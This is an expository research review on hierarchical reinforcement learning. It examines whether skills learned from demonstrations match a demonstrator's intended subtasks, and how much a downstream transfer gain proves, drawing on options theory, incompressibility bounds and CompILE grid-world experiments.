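# Downstream transfer as evidence that learned skills match a demonstrator's intended subtasks

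## Skills, subtasks and what a transfer test measures

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone or something performing a task. If a person makes tea, for example, the recording holds the state of the kitchen at each moment (where the kettle is, how much water is in it, whether the switch is down) and what the person did next. Demonstrations are useful in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent that starts with some of the demonstrator's ability has less to learn by trial and error.

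Recordings of this kind are long and don't mark where filling the kettle ended and boiling the water began. Segmentation divides a demonstration into consecutive pieces and assigns each to a skill, a reusable behaviour that lasts several steps. A program might cut the tea recording into four skills: fill the kettle, boil the water, put a teabag in the cup, and pour. The demonstrator presumably also had a list in mind, made up of intended subtasks, which are the parts of the task they were pursuing as units. Whether the two lists are the same is an open question.

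Researchers sometimes test indirectly whether learned skills match the demonstrator's intended subtasks. They give the skills to an agent with a new task, such as making coffee, and find that it learns faster than an agent without them. From this transfer, they infer that the skills are the intended subtasks. The strength of that inference depends on what a skill is, what the test compares and what "intended" means.

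### Skills as options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills the formal definition that much of the field still uses. They called a skill an option, and defined it by three components:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. For "boil the water", these are the states in which the kettle has water in it and stands on its base.
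- The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state: press the switch if it is up, otherwise wait.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. It is 0 while the water is cold and 1 once it boils.

To run an option, the agent draws an action from π, observes the new state, stops with probability β and otherwise draws again. When the option stops, a high-level policy chooses the next one. A primitive action, one of the environment's basic single-step actions, is an option that always lasts one step. An agent can therefore use the same learning algorithm to choose among skills and primitive actions.

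The definition of an option is broad. It covers macro-actions, which execute a fixed sequence of primitive actions regardless of the state. It also covers options whose stopping rule depends on what has happened since they began, including how much time has passed. For example, "press the switch and stop after three minutes" is a valid option.

The definition of an option does not include a goal. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that an option need not optimise anything. In the extreme case, it could start anywhere, never stop and act arbitrarily. Many methods do give each option an objective, because this narrows the search for useful options. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) goes further and makes a subgoal an explicit component of every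 skill. Its algorithm infers the subgoal from the demonstrator's behaviour. Saying that an option is an intended subtask therefore implies that it has a goal, which the definition does not require.

Klissarov and colleagues list several benefits of skills. Skills can improve exploration, because an agent that commits to a course of action for many steps gets further than one that reconsiders at every step. They can help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to a reward, because there are fewer decisions to consider. They also shorten planning, can carry over to new tasks, and can make an agent's behaviour easier for people to interpret.

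Of these, only interpretability depends much on whether a person would recognise the skills. Exploration and planning need skills that take the agent somewhere useful in its environment, and the demonstrator's way of dividing the task is just one source of such skills. The survey also notes that a badly matched set of skills can slow learning, and that finding skills can take more experience than solving the task directly. According to the survey, it is "still not clear what constitutes good structure".

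### The standard transfer test

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete version of the usual test in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers wood and stone and crafts tools from them. The test has four steps.

1. *Learn skills from demonstrations.* A planning program played 500 episodes of each of several tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. The segmentation method, HiSD, then grouped the recorded images by visual similarity, with a penalty for assigning images close together in time to different skills. It used no action records and no labels, only an upper limit on the number of skills.
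2. *Turn the skills into options.* For each skill, the researchers trained a policy to imitate what the planner did in the corresponding pieces, plus two classifiers that judge when the skill may start and when it should stop. This step did need the recorded actions.
3. *Add the options to the agent's primitive actions and train it on a downstream task.* The task was to craft a wooden pickaxe, with a sparse reward: +1 on completion and nothing before.
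4. *Compare with an agent that has only primitive actions* and learns by the same algorithm.

The transfer gain is the improvement in learning speed or final score that comes from having the skills. It was large here, since the agent with HiSD's skills, including longer ones that HiSD composed from shorter ones, came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps, while the agent with only primitive actions never solved the task. An earlier, simpler test of this type, *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020), found that options cut from human demonstrations greatly sped up learning in a small world of four connected rooms.

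Step 4 compares having these skills with having no skills, so a gain shows only that the skills are better than none, not that they are better than other skills of similar length. When the reward is sparse, a baseline without skills is very easy to beat. Harvey and colleagues also tested skills from CompILE, an older segmentation method. On the stone-pickaxe demonstrations with a fixed order of steps, CompILE's segments overlapped the labelled subtasks by only 40% on average, against 65% for HiSD's. An agent with CompILE's skills still reached a reward of about 0.7, while an agent with only primitive actions earned nothing.

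The researchers also made a more useful comparison, with agents given skills built from the labelled subtasks. HiSD's agent nearly matched that benchmark in Craftax. In a similar test in Minecraft, it solved the task half the time, while agents with the labelled skills always did. Better-fitting skills therefore tended to do better, which gives some support to treating transfer as evidence of a match. That support is limited because the best HiSD agent also had composite skills that the CompILE agent lacked, and HiSD's agent did worse with only its simple skills.

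The choice of downstream task also matters. The planner had to make a wooden pickaxe before it could make a stone one, so the "new" task was a stage of an earlier one. Skills that capture almost any sensible part of the planner's action sequence would help with that task.

### Boundary match and goal match

A learned skill can match an intended subtask in two senses. Boundary match means that the learned skills start and stop where the intended subtasks do. A common measure of this is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that the program found. Goal match means that a learned skill is directed at the demonstrator's goal in that part of the demonstration, including when circumstances change.

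A learned skill can easily match the boundaries of a person's subtask without matching what the person intended. Suppose that every tea demonstration uses the same kettle, filled to the same line, and that the water takes three minutes to boil. A program learns the skill "press the switch and stop after three minutes". Its boundaries fall exactly where the person's do, so its F1 score is perfect. But if the kettle is filled to the top, the skill stops before the water boils, whereas the person would keep waiting.

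Something very similar happens in real systems. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, then press a button. The policy succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds while nothing in the scene changed, it succeeded in 16. Nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early.

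Two further interventions showed that the policy was using elapsed time, at least partly, to decide when to stop. When the researchers kept the images from the pauses out of the policy's memory, success returned to roughly its old level. When they removed the pauses but made the time stamps in memory run 50% fast, the policy again stopped early, and when the time stamps ran at half speed, it performed extra repetitions. The demonstrations had proceeded at such a steady pace that elapsed time alone predicted the number of finished repetitions 89% of the time, so a policy that relied on it could fit them very well.

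The rule for acting can go wrong in the same way as the rule for stopping. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. When the researchers moved the object the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still went towards the old place, and when they removed the object, the gripper closed on nothing.

This is a failing of particular policies and training data, and it can be fixed. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, trained a policy on demonstrations rearranged so that objects appeared all over the workspace. On tests that swap objects' positions, it succeeded in 94% of episodes in one group of tasks and about half in two others, where no earlier policy in their comparison exceeded 20%. When they shuffled the object positions supplied to the policy but left the camera images correct, success fell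 from 96.5% to 21.5%, a change that would have barely affected a policy replaying a memorised movement.

Each of these policies is a rule for acting and stopping learned from demonstrations, not a set of skills cut from them, but a single skill is the same kind of rule on a smaller scale. If time and progress always go together in the recordings, we cannot tell from them which one a skill depends on. A downstream task separates the two only if it happens to vary one without the other. For example, the three-minute skill transfers well to making coffee if the kettle is filled to the same line, because time and progress still go together.

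Harvey and colleagues came close to building this skill deliberately. Their learned stopping classifiers proved unreliable in Minecraft, so they relied partly on fixed time limits instead. The agents with skills still outperformed the agents without them.

### What the demonstrator intended

Researchers can sometimes look up what a scripted demonstrator intended. In *CompILE* (2018), where agents collect objects in a grid world, each intended subtask is an item on the task list that generated the behaviour. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for training agents to follow instructions, includes a bot that simulates a human teacher and keeps its current subgoals in a stack, a list with the most recent entry first. *Think Before You Act* (2023) used these subgoals to produce written descriptions of what the bot was doing at each stage.

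Even when a bot's subgoals are recorded, it can be unclear which ones count as intended subtasks. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) describes an episode in which the bot starts with one subgoal, to go to the blue key. When it reaches a closed door, it adds a second subgoal, to open the door, and deletes it once the door is open. Opening the door was not part of the initial plan, but the bot was certainly pursuing it at the door. Whether a program that lists both subgoals matches the bot's intended subtasks therefore depends on when we read the bot's stack of subgoals.

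Other labels come from outside the demonstrator. Harvey and colleagues derived theirs from changes in the game, such as a new item in the inventory, and say they do not regard these "ground truth" labels as universal truths. The labels record what the player achieved, which for an efficient planner is probably close to what it was pursuing. But the Minecraft demonstrations came from a neural network that wandered and took redundant actions, so a block of dirt it dug up may have served no purpose.

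People have no stack to read, so researchers ask them what they were doing. In *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) had 32 people film their own kitchens with a head-mounted camera and afterwards narrate the videos, "thus reflecting true intention". The participants surely knew better than a stranger what they were doing, but their reports still had gaps. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them, which the researchers attributed to attention having moved on to the next goal. The narrations also came late, so other people had to mark when each action began and ended, and they did not always agree.

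For *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) asked a new group of participants to say what they did, how and why. Participants gave reasons in 11,540 narrations, compared with about 59,000 labelled actions. The recordings also show that people interleave their subtasks. For example, a cook making carbonara prepares for one step in the middle of another. No algorithm that divides a recording into consecutive segments, with one skill at a time, can reproduce that structure.

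Researchers can check directly whether learned skills match the intended subtasks when the demonstrator is a program with a readable task list. When the demonstrator is a person, they have only partial reports, so they are more tempted to use transfer in place of the missing evidence.

### How much a gain should count

*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) treats transfer as evidence that learned skills match subtasks. Its agent learned options from demonstrations of shorter tasks and reused them on a longer one, and the text says that this "confirms our hypothesis" that options can model subtasks. The work also measured the correspondence between options and subtasks directly, so its conclusion does not rest on reuse alone. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests in separate analyses whether the learned skills capture the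 subtasks in the demonstrations and whether they help in new mazes. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) also reports two separate findings, that its skills align with human intuition and that they yield high success rates.

Some authors include reuse in the idea of a subtask. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on subtasks that recur across tasks, because their solutions are reusable. This is a sensible way to choose skills, but it assumes that subtasks transfer and does not consider what a demonstrator intended.

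Where the claim is about a demonstrator, Bayes' rule says how far a gain should move an observer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(gain | match) / P(gain | no match)

The odds of a match are the probability that the skills match the intended subtasks divided by the probability that they do not. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a gain if the skills match divided by the probability of a gain if they do not.

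In a hypothetical example, an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the learned skills match the intended subtasks, which is odds of about 0.43. The test is easy: matching skills produce a gain with probability 0.9, and skills that do not match produce one with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and a gain raises the odds to about 0.64, which is a probability of 0.39. The observer should still think that the skills probably do not match.

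Suppose the test is demanding enough that skills that don't match the intended subtasks produce a gain with probability only 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the same gain raises the observer's probability of a match to 0.79.

| Test | P(gain) if match | P(gain) if no match | Match after a gain | Match after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

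Skills that match the intended subtasks do equally well in both tests. The difference between the tests comes entirely from how often the wrong skills succeed, and a comparison with primitive actions alone does not measure that rate.

Failure on the easy test is more informative than success. Matching skills fail it with probability 0.1 and other skills with probability 0.4, so a failure divides the odds of a match by four and leaves the probability of a match at about 0.10. This holds only if matching skills succeed nine times in ten. They might not, because they may not be useful in the new task, or the agent may have learned the right subtask badly.

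Adding more easy tests doesn't help much either. Three gains would bring the observer to 0.59 if the tests were independent, but they rarely are. For example, a skill that works for coffee because the kettle is always filled to the same line will work for cocoa for the same reason.

The calculation also requires the observer to specify which kind of match is being tested. The three-minute skill has boundary match but not goal match, so a gain from it would correctly indicate boundary match but wrongly suggest goal match.

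The values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 are only illustrations. Skills can produce a gain by compressing the solution to a task or by improving exploration, and it is unclear how often either requires the demonstrator's own subtasks. The rest of the inquiry is about what these two probabilities are in practice.

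## Theory of when skills speed up learning

Theory can help estimate these probabilities. If we know what a set of skills must do to speed up learning, we can ask whether skills that match the intended subtasks are more likely to do it than skills that don't. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) gave the first precise answer to the question in its title, for a restricted class of tasks.

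These tasks are deterministic and have a single goal and a sparse reward, as in solving a Rubik's cube. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to the goal. The state in which a skill starts determines its whole sequence of actions. As in the standard transfer test, the agent can use the skills alongside its primitive actions.

### Two measures of difficulty

Li and colleagues divide learning into two stages. The agent first has to stumble on the goal, and then has to work out from its experience which action is best in each state. They measure the difficulty of the second stage as follows:

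learning difficulty = number of actions × mean length of the shortest solution

The number of actions includes any skills, and the mean is over the starting states that the agent will face. The formula is based on value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each state is. Each sweep through every action in every state moves information about the reward one step back from the goal, so a state twelve steps away needs about twelve sweeps. A skill shortens solutions, because running it counts as a single step, but it also makes each sweep take longer, because it adds an action to try in every state.

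The measure for the first stage uses q(s), the chance that an agent acting at random reaches the goal from state s before it gives up:

exploration difficulty = mean of −log q(s)

If random behaviour solves a task one time in a million, the agent needs about a million attempts to find its first solution. Measured as a logarithm (to base 10, for example), the task's difficulty is 6.

Both measures are rough, since they ignore the details of the learning algorithm. The researchers checked them against four algorithms in four environments, with 32 action sets in each. A weighted combination of the two measures usually correlated at around 0.7 or more with the amount of experience the agent needed, but at only 0.40 for one algorithm in a sliding-tile puzzle. They chose the weights to maximise the correlation and left out runs that never converged, so the measures probably predict new cases somewhat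 less well.

### Incompressibility

Skills shorten solutions in much the same way that abbreviations shorten a text, which works only if the same strings keep coming up. Li and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call incompressibility. It compares the information needed to specify a solution with the information that a string of primitive actions of that length could carry. Roughly,

incompressibility ≈ H(p) / (d × log |A|)

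Here H(p) is the entropy of the starting states, which is the average number of bits it takes to specify one of them. The mean length of the shortest solution is d, and |A| is the number of primitive actions. The exact definition also accounts for the information about where a solution ends:

IC = the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of [H(p) − log((1 − ε)/ε)] / [d × log(|A|/(1 − ε))]

The number ε is an assumed chance that the solution ends at each step.

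Suppose an agent has four primitive actions and receives a list of three errands, chosen from five with repeats allowed. Each errand takes four actions. There are 125 possible lists, so specifying one takes about 7 bits, whereas a sequence of twelve actions could carry 24 bits. The exact formula gives an incompressibility of 0.19, so the solutions contain a lot of repetition that skills could exploit. When incompressibility is near 1, solutions look like random strings of actions, and skills can hardly shorten them.

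The main theorem limits how much skills can reduce learning difficulty. For macro-actions, in environments where no action sequence solves more than one state, it becomes

new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ (|A₊| log |A|) / (|A| log |A₊|) × IC

where |A₊| is the number of actions including the skills. In the errand example, five macro-actions would bring the total to nine, and the right-hand side would be 0.28. No set of five macro-actions, whatever they do, could bring the learning difficulty below 28% of its original value.

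When incompressibility is high enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and every possible set of macro-actions makes learning from experience harder. A sufficient condition is

1 − IC ≤ (1 − 1/ln |A|) / (|A| + 1)

This requires an incompressibility of at least 0.944 with four primitive actions and at least 0.978 with three. Even the 2×2 Rubik's cube, which has three primitive actions in the researchers' version, has an incompressibility of only 0.81, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful macro-actions there.

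For exploration, the corresponding bound has no penalty for extra actions. However, Li and colleagues prove that in some environments every macro-action makes exploration harder too. Roughly, these are environments where nearly every action sequence solves something and each state matters in proportion to the chance that random actions solve it. They also construct cases where skills make exploration easier and learning from experience harder, and conclude that skills are better suited to helping with exploration.

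These quantities depend on the number of actions, the length of the solutions and how often each starting state comes up, not on what the demonstrator intended. By the measure of learning difficulty, the best skill solves the whole task from any state. In the errand example, it would reduce the difficulty from 48 to 5 (five actions, and solutions one step long), but it would contain no subtask boundaries.

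### How intended skills can do worse than unintended ones

The table below gives a hypothetical example with four primitive actions and a mean solution length of 12. The last column is simplified by assuming that random behaviour can find only the shortest solution to each task.

| Skills added | Actions | Mean solution length | Learning difficulty | Random behaviour succeeds once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
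| None | 4 | 12 | 48 | 16.8 million attempts |
| Two intended skills, rarely useful | 6 | 9 | 54 | 10.1 million attempts |
| One unintended skill | 5 | 7 | 35 | 78,000 attempts |
| Two intended skills, often useful | 6 | 6 | 36 | 47,000 attempts |

The first pair of intended skills shortens solutions by a quarter but increases the number of actions by half, so learning difficulty rises from 48 to 54. Two extra skills reduce the difficulty only if they bring the mean solution length below 8. A single extra skill only has to bring it below 9.6, and the unintended skill brings it well below that, reducing the difficulty to 35. The unintended skill might join the end of one subtask to the start of another that always follows it.

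The second pair of intended skills gives a gain of 36, almost the same as the unintended skill. An observer could not tell from these two gains alone which agent had the demonstrator's subtasks.

The results differ slightly in the last column, where even the rarely useful pair helps a little and the often useful pair does better than the unintended skill. Whether matching skills produce a gain can therefore depend on whether the agent's main problem is finding the goal or learning from what it has found.

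Unintended skills like this also occur in practice. Li and colleagues applied LEMMA, a method that looks for macro-actions that compress solutions, to a version of the CompILE grid world in which the agent picks up two objects in order. One of the macro-actions it found was "pick up, up, up, right, right, right, pick up". Each pick-up completes an intended subtask, so this macro-action finishes one subtask and then carries out all of the next. Including the walk between the objects helped compress solutions because the objects were always in the same places.

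### Tests in four environments

Li and colleagues tested the theory in four environments:

- CliffWalking, a small grid where the agent always starts in one corner and walks to another;
- CompILE2, the two-object grid world just described;
- the 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles on a 3×3 board;
- the 2×2 Rubik's cube.

The researchers used 32 action sets in each environment. One contained only the primitive actions, and the other 31 added macro-actions. Six of those 31 sets were derived from LEMMA's output, and 25 were generated at random. The researchers compared the best of the 31 sets with the primitive actions alone. As the theory predicts, the best improvement tended to be smaller in environments with higher incompressibility, for all four learning algorithms. The trend for each algorithm is based on only four data points, one per environment.

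This result does not prove that random skills help, because the comparison gives the best set's performance without identifying whether that set was random. The researchers also biased the random sets towards the goal. In CliffWalking, choosing all directions with equal probability produced several sets that made the agent drift left or down, so it almost never found the reward. The researchers instead used probabilities that made about half of the moves in the macro-actions go right, towards the goal, and fewer than a tenth go left. In the 8-puzzle, they favoured moves that push the gap towards the corner where it belongs.

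The appendix does show how much the direction of drift matters. The CliffWalking sets still drifted in different directions, and as a result the amount of experience the agent needed varied by seven orders of magnitude. A macro-action that happens to push the agent towards the goal can be extremely useful without matching anything a demonstrator would call a subtask, while one that pushes it away from the goal can make the task nearly impossible. The probability that unintended skills produce a gain therefore depends on which unintended skills we have in mind.

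The researchers also tried options learned by LOVE, a method that searches for skills that compress recorded behaviour. The ratios below are the experience the agent needed with the options divided by the experience it needed without them, so a smaller ratio means a larger gain.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with options ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
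| CompILE2 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Rubik's cube (2×2) | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The first two gains amount to roughly 140,000 and 4,000 times less experience. CliffWalking is an extreme case because it has only one starting state and a single skill can contain the entire 13-step route. LEMMA's macro-action there was exactly this route.

The gains in the two puzzles are much smaller, and the margins of error (0.19 and 0.17) are too wide to say which gain is larger. Both gains may also be overestimated, because the researchers recorded a ratio of 1 whenever the options failed to help, even if the options did harm.

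### Why matching skills might still be the ones that help

The demonstrator's intention does not appear in the formulas, but it could help predict the quantities that do. People who carry out many related tasks have reason to divide them into parts they can reuse, and a scripted demonstrator builds each demonstration from a list of such parts. If the intended subtasks are the parts that recur across tasks, they are also the parts that compress well. Skills that match them should then shorten solutions more than other skills of similar length, and a transfer gain would be good evidence of a match.

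In the errand example, the learning difficulty is 48 without skills. With five skills that match the five errands, every solution is three steps long, and the difficulty falls to 9 × 3 = 27.

Suppose a program cuts the demonstrations in the wrong places, so that each of its five skills consists of the last two actions of one errand and the first two actions of another. There are 25 ordered pairs of errands, so five skills cover a fifth of them. A list of three errands has two joins, and at each join there is a one-in-five chance that a skill applies, which saves three steps. The mean length falls only from 12 to 10.8, and the difficulty rises to about 97. The misplaced skills are as long and as numerous as the matching ones, but they double the difficulty, while the matching skills nearly halve it. In this setting, a gain would be strong evidence against the misplaced cuts.

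Matching the goals of the intended subtasks should also help, because a skill that pursues a goal adapts to the state. Li and colleagues prove a version of their bound that allows a larger reduction in learning difficulty when skills can produce more distinct action sequences. For example, a skill that fills a kettle from any starting level can replace many macro-actions that each work from only one level.

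They also show that, under some approximations, their incompressibility measures lead to the objectives that LOVE and LEMMA use to choose skills. Searching for skills that compress is thus close to searching for skills that speed up learning. If the intended subtasks compress best, either search should find them.

Recent evidence from language-model agents supports part of this argument. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to label each of an agent's actions with a category, such as "explore" or "take". They then built a dictionary of label sequences that recurred in the agent's successful attempts. During training, the agent received less reward for a success if describing its actions took many dictionary entries. They compared this penalty with a penalty on the number of steps and with no penalty. The table gives success rates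 on household tasks in unfamiliar scenes (ALFWorld), a cooking game and arithmetic puzzles.

| Penalty during training | Household tasks | Cooking game | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Number of steps | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| Number of dictionary entries | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

The dictionary did best on all three, and the results from the cooking game show that it did more than reduce the number of steps the agent took. In that game, penalizing steps led the agent to burn ingredients by cooking them again, and the agent did worse than with no penalty.

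But much of the gain did not depend on meaningful units. When Xu and colleagues assigned the labels for the arithmetic puzzles at random, the agent still solved 75.2% of them, keeping more than half of the improvement from the real labels. They explain that almost any consistent pressure towards compression discourages wasted steps. With a larger language model, the dictionary's advantage over the plain penalty on steps shrank to about one percentage point. The experiment also had no demonstrator, since the dictionary came from the agent's own successes and the categories from the researchers. It therefore supports the claim that recurring structure helps, but not the claim that someone intended this structure.

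### When recurring subtasks are a poor guide

The misplaced cuts did badly in the errand example because the errands could come in any order. If the same three errands always come in the same order, there is only one twelve-action solution. Three matching skills then give a learning difficulty of 7 × 3 = 21, while two skills that cut the solution in half, through the middle of the second errand, give 6 × 2 = 12. The unintended skills do better, so a gain is almost no evidence of a match. A transfer test can therefore distinguish matching skills from unintended ones only if the downstream tasks combine the subtasks in new ways. In the Craftax test described earlier, making a wooden pickaxe was a stage of making a stone one, so the test required little recombination.

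The argument also assumes that the intended subtasks recur in the downstream task, not just in the demonstrations. Suppose the agent has all five errand skills, but the new task consists of one errand, done once, and eight actions that the skills don't cover. The skills save three steps, but the learning difficulty rises from 48 to 9 × 9 = 81, so the agent learns more slowly even though its skills match the intended subtasks perfectly.

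A subtask can also be intended but rare. Compression favours frequent sequences, because a rarely used abbreviation saves less space than its dictionary entry takes up. Xu and colleagues had this problem in the cooking game, where most recipes were simple. When they built the dictionary partly from a store of past successes, sequences from the simple recipes crowded out those that the hard recipes needed. Removing the store raised success on the hard recipes from 9.0% to 18.5%. Similarly, a program that compresses a year of a cook's recordings may well leave out the parts of a complicated dish made only once, even though the cook intended each of them.

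### Limits of the theory and later work

The bounds limit how much skills can help when incompressibility is high, but they don't guarantee that any particular set of skills will help when it is low, as the misplaced errand skills show. The theory also assumes that the skills are given and work perfectly. It leaves out the difficulty of learning them, so a skill that solves the whole task looks ideal even though learning it may be as hard as solving the original problem.

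The restriction to environments without chance is less serious. Li and colleagues show in an appendix that the main bound on learning difficulty still holds in random environments if one replaces the length of the shortest solution with an average over several short action sequences, weighted by how likely each is to succeed. *The Limits of Temporal Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Li, 2025) presents the result for sparse-reward environments with discrete states and finitely many actions. The result does not cover robots that move continuously or tasks that give rewards along the way.

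Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, study when dividing a task into subproblems provably helps. Their algorithm simultaneously learns how to solve the subproblems and how to choose among them. In one example, a building has four rooms, and each subproblem is to reach one of a room's exits. Movement works the same way in every room, so the agent can learn how it works once and use that knowledge in all four.

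For tasks with a sparse reward and a goal, they prove an upper limit on the number of episodes that the algorithm needs. This limit is lower than the one for a comparable algorithm without subproblems by a factor equal to the number of high-level states (the four rooms in this example). The result requires that as the agent gets better at a subproblem, both the places where it ends up and the reward it collects approach those of the best solution. Because the result only compares upper limits, it doesn't prove that the algorithm without subproblems needs more episodes.

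Every skill adds to learning difficulty, whereas the limit that Jonsson and colleagues prove does not grow with the number of subproblems, because they all share the same dynamics. A large set of intended skills may therefore add less difficulty than the value of 54 in the earlier example suggests. But the researchers give the algorithm its subproblems in advance, and these are useful because the rooms are alike. The proof does not depend on whether a demonstrator would have divided the task by rooms.

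A large set of skills can still be a problem if the skills have little in common. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much data an agent needs at each level, and both estimates grow in proportion to the number of skills. If the skills have to cover every possible sequence of primitive actions, the agent needs more data than it would without them. With four primitive actions and five-step skills, covering every sequence would take 1,024 skills. This agrees with the earlier result that skills help when a few of them cover most of what the agent has to do.

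All of this work explains gains by the structure of tasks and solutions, but a gain can also come from a fault in the learning algorithm. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, studied option-critic, a method that learns options from reward, without demonstrations. In a four-room grid, going from one option to eight reduced the average time to reach the goal from 963 steps to 117. When they forced every option to stop after a single step, the average still fell to 123.

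The options had been getting stuck repeating the first action that looked good in a given state. Extra options helped because they rarely all got stuck in the same place. When some random exploration was added during training to prevent this, a single option needed only 37 steps. Shorter solutions cannot explain the original gain, since it was almost as large when every option lasted just one primitive action.

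## Experiments in which the intended subtasks are known

Theory shows that unintended skills can speed up learning, but not how often they do so in practice. To find out, researchers need demonstrations whose intended subtasks are known. They can then measure how well the learned skills match those subtasks, measure the transfer gain separately, and check whether the two are correlated. The grid world in *CompILE* makes this possible, and later experiments have reused it.

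### The object-collecting grid world

The world is a 10 × 10 grid with some walls and six objects in random places. The objects are drawn from ten types, such as hearts and trees. For each demonstration, a program writes a random list of instructions, for example "pick up heart, pick up tree, pick up diamond". A planner then takes the shortest path to the heart, picks it up and goes on to the tree. Each item on the list is an intended subtask, and the researchers know the exact step at which it ends. The recording contains the grid and the planner's actions but not the list.

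The downstream tasks take place in the same world. An agent gets a new scene and a new list, and has 50 steps to finish the list. A sparse reward gives it 1 for collecting everything in the right order and nothing otherwise, while a dense reward gives it 1 for each item it completes. CompILE learned its skills from lists of three items, and the researchers then tested them on lists of three and five. Because the lists are random, the subtasks come in every order. In theory, this is when skills that match the intended subtasks have an advantage over badly segmented ones.

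### How CompILE cuts a demonstration

CompILE processes a demonstration from the beginning, one segment at a time:

1. A neural network reads the remaining states and actions and gives each step a probability of being the end of the current segment.
2. The network summarises that segment as one of ten codes. Each code stands for a skill.
3. CompILE hides the segment and repeats the process on what is left.

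A second network, the skill policy, receives the code and the current state and is trained to reproduce the planner's actions in that segment. CompILE trains both networks together to make the reproduction as accurate as possible, while favoring segments about three steps long and equal use of all the codes. During training, it blurs the boundaries so that a step can belong partly to one segment and partly to the next, which lets it adjust the boundaries gradually instead of trying every combination.

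The skill policy uses one code for each segment. If a segment ran from the middle of one subtask to the middle of the next, that code would have to convey two targets. The actions are easier to reproduce when segments end where the planner changes target, so training CompILE favors the true boundaries even though the list is not part of its input.

It does get one important hint, the number of segments. The researchers set this to the number of items in the list, either three or five. They tested the effect of a wrong number in a second environment, where a two-jointed arm touches coloured balls in a listed order. With the correct number, three, CompILE placed 62.0% of the boundaries at exactly the right step. This fell to 53.4% when they set the number to four and to 29.8% when they set it to five. The share of exact boundaries therefore more than halved, though the researchers call the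 decline slight. Some of the lost boundaries were only one step off, so the F1 score fell less, from 0.79 to 0.66, when a cut one step away also counted as correct.

The hint matters when inferring intentions, because anyone who can supply the number of subtasks in a demonstration already knows something about the subtasks the demonstrator intended.

### Boundaries and transfer in CompILE

CompILE reliably found the boundaries on pick-up lists, even when the lists grew from three items to five. This was a favourable case because the planner takes a pick-up action at the end of every subtask and at no other time, so each true boundary is visible in the recording.

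Lists made up only of objects to visit were harder. The planner sometimes walked over one object on its way to another, and the recording doesn't show which of the two it was meant to visit. The learned stopping rule sometimes failed in these cases. In the arm environment, where movements are smooth, CompILE's F1 score for exact boundaries was 0.74, compared with 0.39 for a simpler method that cuts wherever the planner's action was hardest to predict.

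For the transfer test, the researchers gave an agent CompILE's ten skills alongside the eight primitive actions. They compared it with an agent that had only primitive actions and with one that had learned from the same number of demonstrations without cutting them into segments. With a sparse reward, only the agent with CompILE's skills learned the pick-up tasks, with either three or five objects. The failure of the agent trained on uncut demonstrations shows that the gain did not come simply from exposure to the planner's demonstrations.

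The published learning curves show one representative run per agent, although the researchers saw the same pattern in other runs. On the easy task, which had a dense reward, the agent with only primitive actions learned in the fewest episodes, so the skills slowed learning there even though they made the hard task possible.

### Codes for places

When the researchers ran each CompILE skill in 1,000 random scenes and mapped where it stopped, they found that the codes stood mainly for locations, not for the types of object named in the planner's list. A code that seemed to mean "pick up the heart" in one demonstration meant something closer to "pick up the object in the upper right". Without this test, an observer would probably have concluded that CompILE had recovered the planner's subtasks, because it had found the right boundaries and its skills had solved new tasks that the other agents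 could not.

The skills were slightly sensitive to the objects themselves, since they could distinguish two objects that lay close together. Harvey and colleagues likewise describe CompILE's skills as redundant and centred on locations. By the definitions used here, the skills had excellent boundary match but little goal match.

Location codes can reproduce the demonstrations because the heart is in only one place in each scene. If it is in the upper right, "heart" and "upper right" usually refer to the same object and lead to the same actions. CompILE's training rewards accurate actions, so it does little to favor either description.

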